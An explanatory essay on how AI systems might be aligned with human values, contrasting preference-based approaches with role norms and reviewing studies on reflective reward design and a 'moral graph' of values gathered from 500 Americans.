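Zhi-Xuan and her co-authors conclude that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, which the people it affects should agree on. A good general-purpose assistant would admit uncertainty about what its user wants, and would not assume without good reason that a preference from one context applies in another. It would help the user think through hard choices without pretending to know the answer, allow the user's values to develop, and refuse to harm others on the user's behalf. They argue that chatbot training already works somewhat like this, because annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful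 or harmless, not whether they personally want it.

The best reply is that a system should satisfy informed preferences instead of actual ones, meaning what people would want if they knew the relevant facts, were free of addiction and had thought it over. This resolves many awkward cases. For example, Sam, who mistook wasabi for avocado, has no informed preference for wasabi.

Edelman and colleagues answer that somebody still has to decide which facts are relevant and which conditions disqualify a choice, and that preferences can't settle this. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that appealing to informed preferences can't handle every change in what a person prefers. If Mara deliberately takes up a new way of life, her later preferences may be no better informed than her earlier ones.

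These answers show that preferences aren't enough, but role norms also need outside judgements, because somebody has to decide what a good assistant is. Zhi-Xuan and her co-authors leave that to society. They accept that an assistant must still learn what each user prefers, and that learning a simple reward function can be appropriate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade one thing off against another. Ordering Mara's dinner is such a task, but deciding how much of her week she should spend with friends is not.

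Written statements don't avoid the problem either. Edelman and colleagues object to storing values as plain text with no account of what a value is, because vague principles then fail in new situations. They want structured models that separate values, such as love and responsibility, from tastes, fads and addictions, though they say these models are still mostly theoretical. By their standard, "Mara likes spicy food" is a taste, not a value, but it can still help a system choose a restaurant.

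### What alignment papers mean by values

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review by Shazeda Ahmed, Abeba Birhane, Jackie Kay and Kris Shrishak, supports part of this critique. They started from four canonical papers, built up a sample of about 100 commonly cited ones, and annotated 94 for the theory of value implicit in each. They found that most use preferences in place of a definition of values, and that aligning a system with values often meant maximising utility. They also worry that developers are replacing human annotators with language models, which could remove ways for people to contest the values in a system.

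The review builds on Zhi-Xuan's critique, so it isn't an independent test of it. Its sample also grew from four papers, so it represents an influential part of the field better than the whole. A paper doesn't need a definition of value if it only tries to predict which answer people will pick, but the omission matters if it also claims that the resulting system follows human values. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), which analysed 172 papers, similarly objects that missing definitions leave it unclear which problem a paper is trying to solve.

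### Reflecting before a statement is adopted

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a method called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, in which people examine their preferences before a system adopts them. A user names a value, such as respect. The system sorts recordings of an agent's behaviour into clusters and shows her a typical one from each, and she says whether the agent was respectful and why. The system then uses a language model to list features she may be relying on and others she might consider. She says which ones matter to her, and can revise her earlier explanations.

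The system next looks for recordings it is unsure about. If the model gives "respectful" a probability p and "disrespectful" a probability q, its uncertainty is

U = 1 − |p − q|

When the two probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the uncertainty is 0.9, and when they are 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.02. The system asks the person about the most uncertain case. Afterwards, the language model rereads the whole conversation to judge new behaviour.

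In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples on a small grid respected its neighbours' orchards. In the second, 9 people decided whom a self-driving car should endanger in an unavoidable accident. Each participant labelled 50 cases after the dialogue, and the researchers used some of these labels to test the models.

| Model | Respect | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without the reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
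| Language model with the reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Small network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Same network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect are averaged so that guessing would score 50 per cent. People used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair of participants used the same set, which helps explain why pooling everyone's labels failed for respect. On the driving dilemmas, where people agreed more, a simple network trained on their choices did considerably better than the dialogue, but it needed 30 labelled cases from each person, compared with six for the dialogue.

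The gain from reflection is hard to interpret. In interviews, several participants said that the system's suggestions had led them to revise what they meant by respect. According to a longer version of the paper, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), the comparison model used only what people had written before those suggestions, but participants labelled the test cases straight after the dialogue. If the dialogue changed someone's definition, the comparison model was predicting her new judgements from her old explanations. The dialogue may therefore have helped people express what they already thought, or it may have changed their minds. The result also doesn't show whether the new definitions would have lasted.

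### A graph of values

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used reflection to collect values from 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant considered how a chatbot should answer a question from one of three people: a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son refused to do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the January 6th rioters used.

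A GPT-4 chatbot interviewed the participants about what they pay attention to when making such choices, and summarised the answers on a "values card". A card leaves out anything that is only a means to an end. For example, someone picking a restaurant to reconnect with a close friend may check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the quiet reflects a value. A chatbot looking for such values would probably find Mara's friendships more readily than her taste for chilli, regardless of which had made her dinners better.

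Participants then read stories about invented people who moved from one value to another, and said whether each person had become wiser. A person counted as wiser if the new value clarified what mattered about the old one or balanced it with something else important. If a majority said the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values for that context. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

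They ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them. If one participant finds A wiser than B and another finds D wiser than A, then D gets some credit from both votes. On the abortion question, the top value under PageRank, but not under a count of direct votes, was "Informed Autonomy", which came from a woman who had considered an abortion herself. This result is encouraging, but it is only one example.

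The researchers also tested whether the cards apply beyond the question that prompted them. Participants endorsed cards written for other questions as often as cards written for their own, about 38 per cent of the time. But the system had first selected cards similar to each participant's own value, which would tend to make both kinds look relevant.

Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt well represented by the process, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. Many also said they had a clearer idea of what mattered to them, which could mean that the interview uncovered their values or helped form them.

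The arrows are more open to doubt than the cards. GPT-4 wrote the stories, with instructions to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this exposes the method to the model's biases. A persuasive story might lead a majority to endorse a change they would otherwise reject. Showing other participants a story in which someone's values change in the opposite direction would help measure how much of the agreement came from the writing.
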